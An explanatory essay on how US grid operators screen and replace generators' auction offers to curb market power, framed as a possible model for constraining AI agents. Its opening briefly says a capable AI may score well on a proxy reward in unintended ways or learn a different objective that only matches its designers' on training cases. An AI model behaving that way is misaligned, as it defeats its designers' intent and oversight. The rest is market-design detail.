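# Electricity market power mitigation as a model for constraining AI agents

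## Power auctions and the problem of market power

Electricity market power mitigation is how US grid operators stop large generating firms from pushing the price of electricity above its competitive level. The operators run auctions in which firms offer to generate power. They compare a firm's offer with an estimate of what the firm would have asked under competition, check whether a high offer moves the market price, and replace the offer with the estimate if it does. They do not try to change the firms' goal of making a profit. The practice therefore bears on whether rules on actions can constrain a powerful optimizer without changing its goals. An optimizer is any agent, whether a firm or an AI system, that searches for the actions that best serve its objective.

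An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out with little step-by-step human direction. Its objective is the result its choices aim at, such as winning a game or buying a ticket at the lowest price. Specifying an AI system's goals is hard because people can seldom write down everything they care about. Designers therefore reward a measurable stand-in, and a capable system may score well on it in ways nobody wanted. Even a system that behaves well on the cases its designers tried during training may have learned a different objective that happens to agree with theirs on those cases. Limits on actions are therefore an attractive supplement to specifying goals, and power markets offer a long record of such limits applied to firms with strong reasons to get round them. However, a power auction is much narrower than most settings in which AI agents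 act, so evidence about generating firms supports only inferences about AI.

### Who runs the auctions

In much of the United States, a non-profit regional transmission organization (RTO) or independent system operator (ISO), now nearly interchangeable terms, runs both the regional grid and its power auctions. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power sales, oversees six of them: PJM in the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest, the Midcontinent ISO, the California ISO, the Southwest Power Pool, the New York ISO (NYISO) and ISO New England. They manage transmission for 190 million people, according to FERC's *RTO in America*. Texas has a similar market under state oversight. RTO and ISO regions account for about two-thirds of the country's electricity load, according to FERC's *2024 Energy Primer*. The Southeast and most of the West outside California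 keep more traditional arrangements.

FERC approves the rules under which the operators run auctions, including the rules that let an operator override a firm's offer, and it can investigate and penalize firms afterwards. Each market also has a market monitor, a unit inside or outside the operator that watches for market power and works independently of the operator's management. Monitors publish reports at least quarterly, recommend rule changes, help estimate generators' costs and refer suspected violations to FERC (Dupuy 2020, *Regulating Electricity Markets*). They cannot levy fines themselves.

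### How an auction clears

Most operators hold two linked auctions for energy. One sets a schedule for each hour of the next day, and the other adjusts that schedule every few minutes as demand shifts and plants break down. In both, the operator accepts the cheapest offers first until supply meets demand. The last offer accepted sets the price that every chosen seller receives, even those that asked for less. Economists call this a uniform-price auction.

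FERC illustrates the method with three plants. Plant A can produce 600 megawatts (MW) and offers its power at $50 per megawatt-hour (MWh), the energy that one megawatt delivers in an hour. Plant B offers 300 MW at $100, and Plant C offers 150 MW at $150.

| Demand | Plants that run | Price per MWh | Buyers' bill for the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MW | A | $50 | $25,000 |
| 825 MW | A and B | $100 | $82,500 |
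| 975 MW | A, B and C | $150 | $146,250 |

Demand nearly doubles between the first row and the last, but the bill rises almost sixfold because the most expensive plant sets the price for all the others.

The design works well when sellers offer power at marginal cost, the cost of producing one more megawatt-hour, which at a gas plant is mostly fuel. A seller too small to affect the price has good reason to do so. If its plant costs $60 per MWh to run, an offer of $60 means the plant runs whenever the price is above $60, and the seller keeps the difference. An offer of $75 would earn nothing extra when the price is $100, and it would lose a profitable sale whenever the price fell between $60 and $75. An offer of $45 would risk running the plant at a loss. If every seller offers at marginal cost, the operator's ranking of offers is also a ranking of true costs, and the cheapest set of plants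 runs. The last plant accepted, which Penn State's *Uniform Price Auction* calls the marginal unit, roughly covers its running costs, while cheaper plants earn a profit.

Prices also differ from place to place. The locational marginal price (LMP) is the cost of serving one more megawatt-hour at a given point on the grid, and every seller at that point receives it. FERC divides it into the cost of generating the next unit of energy, the cost of energy lost along the wires, and the cost of congestion, which arises when a line can carry no more. Suppose a city uses 500 MW, power from outside costs $30 per megawatt-hour, and the only line into the city can carry 300 MW. Local plants costing $90 must supply the other 200 MW. One more megawatt-hour in the city can come only from those plants, so the LMP there is $90, while just outside the city it stays near $30.

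### Why sellers gain market power for hours at a time

Market power is the ability to profit by moving the price away from its competitive level. Most industries with several sellers have little of it, because when the price rises, customers buy less, rivals sell more, and traders release stocks. These responses are much weaker in electricity markets. Wolak, in *Wholesale electricity market design*, points out that supply must equal demand at every instant and location, that storage is costly, and that no generating unit can exceed its physical capacity, so rivals already at full output cannot respond to a high offer by producing more. Congested lines keep distant competitors from supplying the area. Most customers pay a fixed retail rate, so they have no reason to use less in hours when the wholesale price is high.

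FERC's three plants have a combined capacity of 1,050 MW. When demand is 975 MW, Plants A and B can supply only 900 MW, so the other 75 MW must come from Plant C. That makes C's owner a pivotal supplier, a seller without whose capacity the operator cannot meet demand. Although it has only a seventh of the total capacity, the owner could ask $1,500 instead of $150, and unless some rule stopped it, all 975 MW would sell at $1,500. When demand falls to 825 MW, the operator can do without C, and the owner can no longer raise the price this way. Fusar Bassini, Adelowo and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic bid response under automated market power mitigation in electricity markets*, describe a common measure of this condition, the residual supplier index, which is everyone else's capacity divided by demand. A supplier is pivotal if its index is below 1. When demand is 975 MW, Plant C's index is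 900/975, or about 0.92.

Market share is a poor guide to market power because a firm with a small share of a region's capacity may own the only spare plant behind a full transmission line. Dupuy notes that even an hour of this local monopoly can cost consumers a lot.

Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002), in *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, measured how market power varied over time. For every hour from June 1998 to October 2000, they estimated the price that would have prevailed if each firm in the state had sold power whenever the price exceeded its cost, and compared it with the actual price. Their estimates used engineering data on each plant and averaged over 100 random draws of plant breakdowns. From December to April, when demand was low and winter rain fed the hydroelectric dams, the excess of actual over estimated prices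 accounted for less than 2% of spending in both years, too little to distinguish from zero. In the summer of 2000 it accounted for half. The same firms owned much the same plants in both seasons, but the system needed their output more in the summer.

### Withholding

A firm uses market power by withholding capacity that would be profitable to run at the going price. Suppose a firm owns 1,000 MW that costs $30 per MWh to run. At a price of $50, it earns $20 on each megawatt-hour, or $20,000 an hour. Now suppose it withholds 100 MW, and the price rises to $80 because the operator fills the gap with more expensive plants. The firm then earns $50 on each of its remaining 900 MWh, or $45,000 an hour. The higher price adds $27,000 to its earnings on the power it still sells, which outweighs the $2,000 it loses by withholding the rest.

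The firm would still have profited from a much smaller price increase, as long as it exceeded $2.22 per MWh ($2,000 spread over 900 MWh). A firm that owned only the 100 MW would lose money by withholding it, because it would have nothing left to sell at $80. Withholding is therefore most profitable for sellers with a lot of other output, at times when a small loss of supply raises the price sharply.

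The harm to buyers can be much larger than the gain to the firm. If demand in the area is 5,000 MW, buyers pay $150,000 more for the hour, six times the $25,000 that the firm gains, because every other seller collects the higher price too. Some of the money is wasted on running plants that cost well over $50 when a $30 plant could have produced the same power. The firm can do this without colluding with other sellers, and needs to know only roughly how the price will respond.

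It can withhold the 100 MW in two ways. Under economic withholding, it offers the capacity at such a high price that the operator either passes over it or has to accept it and let it set a high price for everyone. Under physical withholding, it does not offer the capacity at all, for instance by falsely reporting a breakdown. An operator can compare a high offer with an estimate of cost and replace it, but physical withholding leaves no offer to replace, so someone must find out whether the plant could have run. FERC's chronology of the California crisis lists a $13.8 million settlement in January 2003 with the generating company Reliant over two days of physical withholding.

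### California and the spread of automatic mitigation

California's wholesale electricity market, which opened in 1998, broke down in the summer of 2000. Power imports in late summer fell from an average of 6,764 MW in 1999 to 3,627 MW in 2000, while the load on the state's own fossil-fuel plants rose from 5,690 MW to 10,007 MW. The average price on the state's main power exchange reached $166 per MWh in August 2000, compared with a competitive price that Borenstein and colleagues estimated at $76; a year earlier the two figures had been $32 and $31. Spending from June to October rose from $2.04 billion in 1999 to $8.98 billion in 2000. The three economists attributed 59% of the increase to market power, 21% to higher production costs and 20% to profits that low-cost plants would have earned under competition anyway. Their method counts every departure from competitive pricing as market power,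 including those caused by confusion and bad judgment, although most of the other assumptions tend to understate it. Utilities had to buy at these prices and resell at frozen retail rates, and Pacific Gas & Electric, one of the largest, filed for bankruptcy in April 2001. FERC's *Western Energy Crisis Settlements* reports that the commission's staff later concluded that drought, inadequate infrastructure and a flawed market design had contributed to market manipulation, which prolonged and worsened the damage. In June 2001 the commission extended its limits on spot prices to all hours and to 11 western states, as announced in FERC's *Commission Extends California Price Mitigation Plan for Spot Markets to All Hours* (2001).

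Other operators adopted automatic mitigation afterwards, with New York as a model. Fusar Bassini and colleagues date New York's adoption to 1999, but the regulator's own *Order Approving Extension of Automatic Mitigation Procedures Subject to Conditions* (FERC, 2001) points to the summer of 2001. In November 1999 FERC accepted only part of NYISO's mitigation plan. It refused to let the operator replace firms' offers because NYISO had not specified precisely what conduct would trigger this. FERC accepted numerical thresholds in March 2000, but the operator's staff still applied them by hand after the day-ahead auction had cleared, so a correction could take effect only in the next day's auction.

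NYISO argued in its *Exigent Circumstances Filing of the New York Independent System Operator, Inc* (2001), dated May 17, that this delay was "an invitation to exercise market power". It cited June 26, 2000, when buyers paid over $100 million extra. Dynegy, a generating company, later weakened this example by telling FERC that NYISO had conceded that the price spike came from problems in trading between neighbouring markets. FERC nevertheless approved an automated procedure on June 28, 2001, which removed the delay by building the check into the auction software. That summer, prices reached the procedure's $150 trigger 12 times, and the software capped offers on four of those occasions. NYISO estimated that this saved customers more than $11 million.

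New York's first plan dates from 1999, and mitigation there became automatic in 2001. FERC noted that PJM and ISO New England already mitigated automatically, but in narrower circumstances, such as when the grid could not do without a particular plant. New York's procedure covered the state's whole day-ahead market until FERC's *Order on Remand* (2005) confined it to New York City. A federal appeals court had ruled that the commission had not shown that the procedure would leave alone price rises caused by genuine scarcity.

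By then FERC had accepted a procedure for California modeled on New York's, according to a report on the website of Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group. Fusar Bassini and colleagues count six US operators that now use automated mitigation, including the one in Texas. Dupuy describes similar screens at a seventh, the Southwest Power Pool.

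## How conduct-and-impact screening works

The operator's software runs conduct-and-impact screening before an auction's prices become final. A structural test first checks whether grid conditions give a seller market power. If they do, a conduct test checks whether the seller's offer exceeds its reference level, the operator's estimate of a competitive offer, by more than a set margin. The software then tests impact by clearing the market again with the reference level in place of the offer. The operator replaces the offer with the reference level only if the offer raised the price by more than a second margin.

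Each operator sets its margins in its tariff, the rulebook that FERC approves. ISO New England (ISO-NE) has some of the simplest margins, because its *Market Monitoring, Reporting and Market Power Mitigation* (2025) gives most of them as fixed numbers.

### The structural test

ISO-NE runs one structural test for the whole region and another for areas behind congested lines. The regional one is a pivotal supplier test. It compares the energy that a seller offers with the supply margin, the amount by which all offers together exceed what the grid needs:

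supply margin = total supply offered − (demand + reserves)

Reserves are capacity that the operator keeps ready in case a plant or a line fails. A seller that offers more than the supply margin is pivotal. This is the same as having a residual supplier index below 1, once reserves count as part of demand:

residual supplier index = (total supply − the firm's supply) / (demand + reserves)

Counting reserves makes more sellers pivotal. In FERC's three-plant example, the operator could meet 825 MW of demand without Plant C. If the operator must also hold 100 MW of reserves, C's index falls from 900/825, or 1.09, to 900/925, or 0.97, and its owner becomes pivotal.

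ISO-NE repeats this calculation in real time, before each new operating plan and each run of the software that sends instructions to plants. New England had at least one pivotal supplier in 1,486 hours of 2019, about 17% of the year, according to figures that Fusar Bassini and colleagues collected.

The constrained-area test identifies sellers with local market power. In the real-time market, a unit is in a constrained area if it is on the importing side of a full line and the operator could relieve the line by running the unit. In the day-ahead market, ISO-NE instead treats a unit as being in a constrained area if its LMP exceeds the price at the hub, a benchmark for the whole region, by more than $25 per MWh. In the earlier example of a city behind a full line, power cost $90 in the city and about $30 outside, so the local plants would count as being in a constrained area.

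These results determine which margins apply. Units in a constrained area face tight margins, and pivotal sellers elsewhere face wide ones. If a seller is not pivotal and its unit is not in a constrained area, these tests do not limit its energy price, however high, because the design relies on rivals to undercut it. ISO-NE applies the pivotal supplier test only in the real-time market. In the day-ahead market, it screens only units in constrained areas that have an obligation in New England's capacity market, which pays plants to be available.

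In New York, congestion alone triggers the tighter margins. Under NYISO's *Criteria for Imposing Mitigation Measures*, these margins apply in real time whenever a line into a constrained area has a shadow price above $0.04 per MWh. The shadow price is how much total costs would fall if the line could carry one more megawatt, so even slight congestion is enough to trigger them.

### The conduct test

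An offer fails the conduct test if it exceeds a limit tied to the unit's own reference level:

limit = reference level + the lower of (a percentage of the reference level) and (a dollar amount)

Operators derive reference levels from a unit's past accepted offers, past market prices or estimated costs. ISO-NE sets the general margin, which applies to pivotal sellers, at 300% or $100 per MWh, whichever is lower. In constrained areas, the margin is 50% or $25 per MWh, whichever is lower.

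| Reference level | General limit | Constrained-area limit |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $80 | $30 |
| $40 | $140 | $60 |
| $100 | $200 | $125 |
| $200 | $300 | $225 |

The percentage limit applies to units with reference levels below $33.33 under the general test, or below $50 in constrained areas, and the dollar limit applies to units above those levels. Under the general test, a plant with a reference level of $20 can therefore offer at up to four times that level, while a plant at $200 can offer at only one and a half times. The general test also exempts any price below $25. Sellers usually divide a unit's output into blocks at rising prices, and the whole offer fails if any block exceeds the limit.

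NYISO uses the same general margin of 300% or $100, with the same exemption below $25. For constrained areas it calculates the margin from the area's recent history. In the formula that NYISO applies,

margin = 2% × average price × 8,760 / constrained hours

the average price covers the past 12 months, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and constrained hours are those in which a line into the area was congested. If the formula gives more than the general margin in real time, the general margin applies.

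Fusar Bassini and colleagues illustrate the formula with New York's Capital area, which had an average real-time price of $37.98 and 187 constrained hours in 2018. These figures give a margin of $35.58. A seller that added the full margin in every constrained hour would collect an extra $6,654 per megawatt over the year, which is 2% of what a megawatt would earn by running all year at the average price. The formula spreads this fixed annual allowance over the hours in which sellers have local market power, so the more often the lines are full, the less a seller may add in any one hour. With 1,000 constrained hours, the margin would be $6.65.

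NYISO (2021) includes New York City in its definition of a constrained area, and the operator posts margins for nine pockets of the grid there. These margins can change greatly within a few months. In NYISO's *Real Time In City Load Pocket Thresholds* (2024), the margins in force from mid-May ranged from $9.68 on Staten Island to $17.83 in the pocket called Dunwoodie South, compared with $46.29 and $85.16 four months earlier. Changes in average prices and constrained hours explain only part of the difference. With the posted inputs, the plain formula gives Staten Island $14.22 in January and $7.00 in May. In all nine pockets, the posted margin is about 3.3 times the plain result in January and 1.4 times in May, which is consistent with the fuel-price adjustment that the tariff requires. The limit on a seller's markup can therefore loosen sharply without any change in the rule.

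### The impact test

A high offer does no harm to buyers if it leaves the price where it was, and NYISO gives the avoidance of unnecessary intervention as the reason for testing impact. The measure is a difference between two prices at the unit's location:

price impact = LMP with the submitted offers − LMP with reference levels in place of the offers that failed the conduct test

In ISO-NE's general impact test, an offer fails if it raises the price by more than 200% or $100 per MWh, whichever is lower. In constrained areas the threshold is the lower of 50% and $25 per MWh, the same as for conduct. The impact test's percentages are measured from the lower, re-cleared price. Rhodes, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Arbitrage Optimization for Market Monitoring in Gas and Electricity Transmission Networks*, write that an offer fails the general conduct test at four times the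 reference level or $100 above it, and the general impact test if the LMP is three times the re-cleared LMP or $100 above it.

Suppose the transmission line into a city is full, and the city needs 150 MW from two local plants of 100 MW each. Plant X has a reference level of $40 and offers at $120. Plant Y offers at its reference level of $70. The operator takes all 100 MW from Y and the other 50 MW from X, and X sets the price at $120. X's offer would pass the general conduct test, where its limit is $140. But the plants are in a constrained area, where the limit is $60, so the offer fails.

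The software then clears the market again with X at $40. The operator takes all 100 MW from X and 50 MW from Y, and Y sets the price at $70. X's original offer had therefore raised the price by $50. This exceeds the impact margin of $25 (the lower of $25 and 50% of $70, which is $35), so the offer fails this test too, and the operator cuts it to $40. Buyers in the city save $7,500 an hour on the 150 MW. X still receives the LMP of $70. Assuming its costs equal its reference level, it earns $3,000 an hour on 100 MW, compared with the $4,000 it would have earned on 50 MW at $120.

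An offer must exceed both margins before the operator replaces it. For a unit that sets the price, when no other offer fails the conduct test, the highest offer that can stand is therefore

the higher of (reference level + conduct margin) and (re-cleared price + impact margin)

For Plant X these are $60 and $95, so it could offer $95 without mitigation. At that price it would earn $55 on each of 50 MWh, or $2,750, which is less than the $3,000 it earns by offering at cost. It would need a price above $100 to gain from withholding, which the screen prevents. If only the general margins applied, X could offer as much as $170 without mitigation. An offer of $150, for example, would fail the conduct test but raise the price by only $80, less than the $100 allowed.

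ISO-NE simultaneously replaces all the offers that failed the conduct test. This matters when two sellers have market power together. Suppose that X and Y both have reference levels of $40 and both offer at $120. If the software replaced only X's offer, X would supply 100 MW, but the operator would still need 50 MW from Y, so the price would stay at $120. Replacing only Y's offer would also leave the price at $120. Replacing the offers one at a time would therefore show no impact from either, while replacing both lowers the price to $40.

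Joint replacement can also penalize one seller for another's price increase. Suppose X offers at $61, just over its limit, while Y, whose reference level is $45, offers at $120 and sets the price. Replacing both offers lowers the price to $45. The operator attributes the full $75 difference to each offer and cuts both, although replacing X's offer alone would have left the price unchanged.

ISO-NE makes two exceptions for offers that could not have affected the price. A block has no impact if it is cheaper than both the original and the re-cleared LMP, since the unit would have run anyway without setting the price. It also has no impact if it is more expensive than both and the unit has not been running at that block. Neither exception applies to X in the last example, because $61 lies between the two prices.

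New England's day-ahead market measures price impact more crudely, as the LMP at the unit's location minus the LMP at the hub, without clearing the market a second time. A unit is treated as being in a constrained area only if this difference exceeds $25, and the impact margin is never more than $25. Every unit flagged by the structural test therefore fails the impact test, so whether the operator intervenes depends only on the conduct test. This method saves computing time, but it attributes the whole price difference to the seller, even when a congested line would have caused most of it under perfect competition.

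New York's grid operator re-runs the software that schedules its plants, so its comparison includes changes in which plants start up as well as changes in price. The operator skips the extra runs when the submitted offers produce prices too low to make mitigation likely.

### A cap with a penalty

When an offer fails, the operator lowers it all the way to the reference level, not just to the conduct limit it exceeded. Fusar Bassini and colleagues therefore call the design a "price-cap-and-penalty regulation". The conduct limit is the cap, and the penalty is losing the markup that the seller could have kept by staying under it.

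The effect is clearest if Plant Y breaks down and Plant X supplies all the city's power at a time when it needs only 50 MW. The re-cleared price is then X's own reference level of $40. The conduct and impact margins are both 50% of $40, so X's limit under either test is $60. If X offers $60, the offer stands, the price is $60, and X earns $1,000 an hour above its reference level. An offer of $61 exceeds the reference level by $21 and raises the price by the same amount, so it fails both tests. The operator then cuts the offer to $40, and X earns nothing above its reference level, which is $20 less per megawatt-hour than if it had offered $60.

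The operator does not always mitigate an offer of $61. If Plant Y were running and offering at its reference level of $70, Y would set the price whether X offered $61 or $40. The exception for offers below both prices would then apply, and X's offer would stand. A seller knows its own reference level and can calculate its conduct limit exactly, but it cannot see the re-cleared price in advance, and the operator does not tell it when a screen is active. Operators and market experts told Fusar Bassini and colleagues that even large, experienced firms cannot perfectly predict when they will be pivotal or when lines will be congested.

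The penalty for exceeding the margin grows with the margin, because a seller whose offer fails the screen loses the markup it could have taken by staying within it. With no margin, that seller would receive exactly what it would have received by offering competitively, so it would lose nothing by trying. Tightening the margins therefore lowers the cap on markups and weakens the penalty at the same time, unless the operator adds another sanction. Whether the present margins restrain many sellers is disputed.

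Several rules make the penalty larger than the markup on a single block in a single hour. ISO-NE replaces every part of a failed offer, including blocks that were within the limit. If a plant with a reference level of $40 offers its first 250 MW at $45 and its last 50 MW at $90, and the last block fails both tests, the operator cuts all 300 MW to $40. It also cuts the plant's start-up and hourly fees. In each case it uses the lower of the reference level and the submitted figure, so mitigation never raises any part of an offer.

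In the real-time market, the replacement stays in force until the seller has gone a full hour without being pivotal or the unit has spent a full hour outside a constrained area, depending on which test triggered it. NYISO replaces a bid for a plant's minimum output from the first hour the bid fails the impact test through the last, or for the plant's minimum run time if that is longer. The Midcontinent ISO (MISO) goes further by also mitigating an owner's other units in the same constrained area when one unit fails its impact test, as Rhodes and colleagues describe. If the owner fails again there within 90 days, mitigation lasts for seven days.

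An offer that passes the screens can still be challenged. If NYISO finds conduct that falls below its thresholds but departs significantly from competition and has doubled a price, it must ask FERC for authority to mitigate it, unless the seller can show a legitimate competitive reason. ISO-NE's monitor may make similar requests. These requests take far longer than an auction, so they can fix a gap in the rules only for future auctions.

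### Start-up costs, operating limits and make-whole payments

Besides an energy price, an offer includes a start-up fee for the fuel a plant burns when it starts and an hourly no-load fee for costs that do not depend on how much it produces. It also includes operating limits, such as the plant's minimum output and the minimum time it must run once started. If a plant runs on the operator's instructions and the LMP does not cover its offered costs, the operator pays the difference as a make-whole payment. A seller could inflate its fees and collect a larger payment without moving the LMP, and a test of price impact would miss it.

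ISO-NE deals with this by comparing the total cost of running a plant at its minimum output, which it calls the low load cost:

low load cost = start-up fee + hours of running × (no-load fee + minimum output × energy price)

It calculates this figure once from the seller's offer and once from reference levels. The offer fails if the first result is more than 3.00 times the second for a pivotal seller, or more than 1.25 times the second in a constrained area, and no impact test follows.

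Suppose a plant has a $5,000 reference start-up fee, a $500 hourly no-load fee, a minimum output of 50 MW and an energy reference level of $40. Its low load cost over eight hours is $25,000. If the seller doubles the start-up fee, the cost rises to $30,000 and the ratio is 1.20, so the offer passes both tests. At an LMP of $40, the plant earns $16,000 from selling energy, and the make-whole payment rises from $9,000 to $14,000. Because the start-up fee is only part of the low load cost, even the tighter test allows the fee to rise by a large percentage. ISO-NE therefore also caps each fee at three times its reference level whenever the plant runs, whether or not the seller has market power.

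New York tests a plant's make-whole payment as well as its start-up fee. Under NYISO's tariff, a start-up bid fails the conduct test if it exceeds its reference level by more than 200%, or 50% in a constrained area. It fails the impact test if it raises the plant's make-whole payment for the day by more than the same percentages. Doubling the start-up fee in the example raises the fee by 100% and the payment by 56%, so the operator would replace the bid in a constrained area and pay the extra $5,000 elsewhere.

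Operating limits also have reference levels. A seller that overstates its plant's minimum run time can force the operator to keep the plant running, and pay for it, after demand has fallen. ISO-NE allows each time-based limit to exceed its reference level by two hours, and all of them together by six. NYISO allows three hours for each limit and six for all of them together. For limits in other units, both operators set the threshold at 100% above the reference level for minimum values and 50% below it for maximum values. A plant with a reference minimum output of 50 MW could therefore claim a minimum of nearly 100 MW. ISO-NE's software blocks most entries outside these bounds. Sellers can restate some limits during the day, and the market monitor reviews those changes afterwards.

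The strictest margins apply when the operator needs a particular plant for reliability, for instance to support voltage in one part of the grid. Such a plant may have no competitor. ISO-NE then allows the plant's low load cost to exceed the reference figure by only 10%. Outside New York's constrained areas, NYISO allows energy prices to exceed their reference levels by 10% or $10 per MWh, whichever is greater, start-up bids by 10%, and time-based limits by one hour in total. These New York margins apply only if no other seller could have met the need, no other seller bid to meet it, or the owner knew before the day-ahead auction closed that the operator would need the plant. Neither operator requires a separate impact test in these cases.

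### The seller's right to consult and contest

A high offer may reflect a high cost that the operator does not know about, such as a jump in the price of gas that morning. Sellers can therefore ask for a higher reference level before the auction. In New England they must normally submit evidence by 5 p.m. two business days ahead. If costs rise in the last 24 hours, they can contact the market monitor up to 30 minutes before the day-ahead market closes. If the monitor accepts the evidence, it either raises the reference level or treats the offer as having passed the conduct test.

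There is a faster procedure for fuel prices. A seller can submit its expected fuel price with its offer, and the monitor calculates the reference level from the lower of that price and its own estimate. The seller then has five business days to produce an invoice, a quote or similar proof. If it cannot, and it had market power at the time, ISO-NE bars it from using the procedure for that unit for two months, or six months if this happens more than once in a year.

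After the auction, a seller in New England can take the dispute to a neutral reviewer, who removes the mitigation only if the monitor's decision was "clearly erroneous". The seller also has 60 days from receiving the first invoice for the day in question to ask FERC to let it recover its costs. The filing must document the plant's actual fuel and operating costs, explain why they exceeded the reference level and justify the original offer. If the filing succeeds, the seller recovers its costs but not the profit it might have made at a higher price.

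In New York, automation lets the market operator, NYISO, mitigate an offer before consulting the seller. When NYISO mitigates an offer by hand, it must first make a reasonable attempt to consult the seller about its reference levels. Its automated procedures are exempt because there is no time to consult a seller during an auction. If a seller submitted accurate fuel costs on time but NYISO had not finished checking them, NYISO tests the offer again afterwards. If the offer would have passed with the correct fuel cost, NYISO uses the original offer to calculate what it owes the seller.

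These remedies mainly protect the seller whose offer the operator replaced. A mistaken replacement can also lower the price every other seller at the location receives, and under New York's tariff, some price effects cannot be corrected. If NYISO changed market prices by failing to use the best fuel information it had, it must report the effect to FERC's staff and the market.

### How the operators differ

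New England, New York and the Midcontinent ISO all test both conduct and impact. Their main energy margins per MWh are as follows.

| Operator and situation | Conduct margin | Impact margin |
|---|---|---|
| New England, pivotal sellers | Lower of 300% and $100 | Lower of 200% and $100 |
| New England, constrained areas | Lower of 50% and $25 | Lower of 50% and $25 |
| New York, general | Lower of 300% and $100 | Lower of 200% and $100 |
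| New York, constrained areas | 2% × average price × 8,760 / constrained hours | Same formula |
| Midcontinent, broad constrained areas | Lower of 300% and $100 | Lower of 200% and $100 |
| Midcontinent, narrow constrained areas | Net annual fixed cost / constrained hours | Same formula |

MISO's narrow constrained areas are places where the operator expects congestion for more than 500 hours a year and where at least one supplier is pivotal. A broad constrained area consists of the units that significantly affect flows over whichever line is full at the time, so its boundary changes. MISO presumes that enough of these units compete to keep market power modest. If no line or reserve requirement is binding, the operator does not mitigate.

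In narrow areas, MISO sets the margin by dividing a new plant's net annual fixed cost by the number of constrained hours in the year. Net annual fixed cost is what the plant would need each year, per megawatt, to cover costs that do not vary with its output. If that figure were $60,000 and the area had 1,000 constrained hours, the margin would be $60, and a plant that earned the full margin in every constrained hour would just cover its fixed costs. MISO caps the hours in the formula at 2,000, which keeps the margin from shrinking further in the most congested places. The margins in force in June 2025 ranged from $22.05 to $100, according to Rhodes and colleagues. New York's formula also tightens as congestion becomes more frequent, but it limits how much sellers can add to a year's prices and does not depend on the cost of a new plant.

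PJM and California rely on structural tests, and Rhodes and colleagues class them separately for this reason. PJM uses a three-pivotal-supplier test. When a line is full, the operator adds up the power that each supplier could provide to relieve it. It then removes the two largest suppliers along with the one it is testing:

score = (total relief available − the two largest suppliers' relief − the tested supplier's relief) / relief needed

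The supplier fails if the score is 1 or less. Suppose the operator needs 100 MW of relief and five suppliers can provide 60, 50, 40, 40 and 30 MW. For one of the suppliers with 40 MW, the score is (220 − 60 − 50 − 40)/100, or 0.70, so it fails. It would pass a test for a single pivotal supplier, because its rivals could provide 180 MW. PJM's test is stricter because a few large suppliers may be able to raise prices together even when none is indispensable.

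Sellers in PJM submit a cost-based offer alongside their market-based one. If a seller fails the structural test, the operator schedules its plant on the cost-based offer when that is cheaper. PJM has no conduct margin or impact test, so the only markup a failing seller can keep is the allowance of up to 10% that cost-based offers may include. Plant X's $60 offer, which would stand in New England, would fall to at most $44 in PJM. This design avoids the abrupt change in treatment between $60 and $61, but it also replaces offers that would have had little or no effect on the price.

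California also checks whether a full transmission line would still have enough competing supply without three large suppliers. If not, the operator lowers the offers of units that benefit from the congestion to their default energy bids (California's name for reference levels) or to its estimate of the competitive price at their location, whichever is higher. That estimate excludes the effect of the uncompetitive lines. If a unit's default energy bid is $40 and the estimated competitive price is $55, the operator would lower its offer to $55. Texas has its own hybrid.

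Conduct-and-impact screening has also spread beyond the United States to Ontario, which adopted it when it opened a redesigned market in May 2025. Before setting prices, the market's operator compares offers with reference levels and replaces those that fail. It checks for physical withholding separately, after the fact, by comparing the quantity a plant offered with a reference quantity, and it charges the owner if the shortfall raised prices.

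## The case for screening offers and leaving motives alone

Market monitors and many power market designers see nothing wrong with sellers seeking profit. The auction depends on the profit motive to make sellers without market power offer at cost, and that motive does harm only when a seller can move the price. FERC has described a reference level as a proxy for "what a profit-maximizing resource would offer if it had no market power" (quoted in Kelly, Vouras and Amerkhail, 2005, *The Subdelegation Doctrine and the Application of Reference Prices*). When an offer fails the tests, the operator replaces it with this estimate of what the same firm, still seeking profit, would have offered if it had faced enough rivals.

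Monitoring Analytics, the company that monitors PJM, takes a similar view in its *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), a set of slides for PJM's members. It treats competition as a way of regulating prices and says that competitive results "are not automatic" and need effective mitigation rules.

FERC relies on the screens to meet its legal duty to keep wholesale rates "just and reasonable". Outside RTO and ISO markets, a seller must persuade FERC that it lacks market power before it may charge market prices. In an RTO or ISO market, according to Chatterjee (2024), a seller that cannot do so may still charge them by relying on approved monitoring and mitigation. In 2019 FERC stopped requiring sellers in many of these markets to submit its preliminary market power tests. Firms are free to seek profit because the market operator can overwrite their offers.

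### Speed, intent and known rules

A high offer costs buyers the same amount whether the seller planned to raise the price, misjudged its fuel costs or typed the wrong number. The operator compares figures and does not need to know which happened. To prove market manipulation, however, investigators must show that the trader acted knowingly or recklessly, which may take years.

The operator cannot wait years, because one inflated offer can affect thousands of transactions as soon as the auction clears. A fine can punish the seller, but it does not correct the prices. Kelly, then a FERC commissioner, and her two co-authors explain why correcting them later is hard. The operator would have to recalculate prices in all its markets, guess how sellers would have reacted to the new ones, and decide what to pay plants that ran but should not have. FERC ordered refunds after the California crisis,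 and four years later the parties were still arguing over the assumptions.

Monitors also value rules that leave little to judgment. In Order No. 719 (2008), FERC told operators to make their mitigation rules as non-discretionary as possible, so that neither operator nor monitor could favor particular firms and outsiders could check their work. Most reference levels already came from formulas. Kelly and colleagues report that New York's operator received only 11 requests to adjust reference levels in 2004, seven of which concerned bad data or software faults.

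That small number could mean that the formulas worked well, or that few sellers were checking. According to the same article, most mitigation occurred when a seller did not know its reference level, and either failed to realize that its offer was too high or did not expect to set the price. This supports the second explanation. If the article is right, the screens mostly caught careless offers. That strengthens the argument that intent is irrelevant, since the operator corrected those offers without having to accuse anyone. But it fits poorly with the argument that sellers adjust their behavior to rules they know in advance.

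### Why two tests produce fewer false alarms

An operator's estimate of a plant's cost can be wrong, and replacing an honest offer with that estimate does damage. Suppose gas prices jump overnight and raise a 100 MW plant's true cost to $75 per megawatt-hour, while its reference level is still $40. The plant is in one of New England's constrained areas, where its conduct limit is $60, and its owner offers at $75. The area needs 200 MW, and rival plants can supply 300 MW at $60.

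With a conduct test alone, the operator would cut the offer to $40 and run the plant. The price would stay at $60, because the operator would still need 100 MW from the rivals. The owner would lose $15 on every megawatt-hour, or $1,500 an hour, and the region would burn $75 of fuel per megawatt-hour to replace power that costs $60. With an impact test as well, the software calculates a price of $60 with either figure, so the operator leaves the offer alone and the plant correctly stays off.

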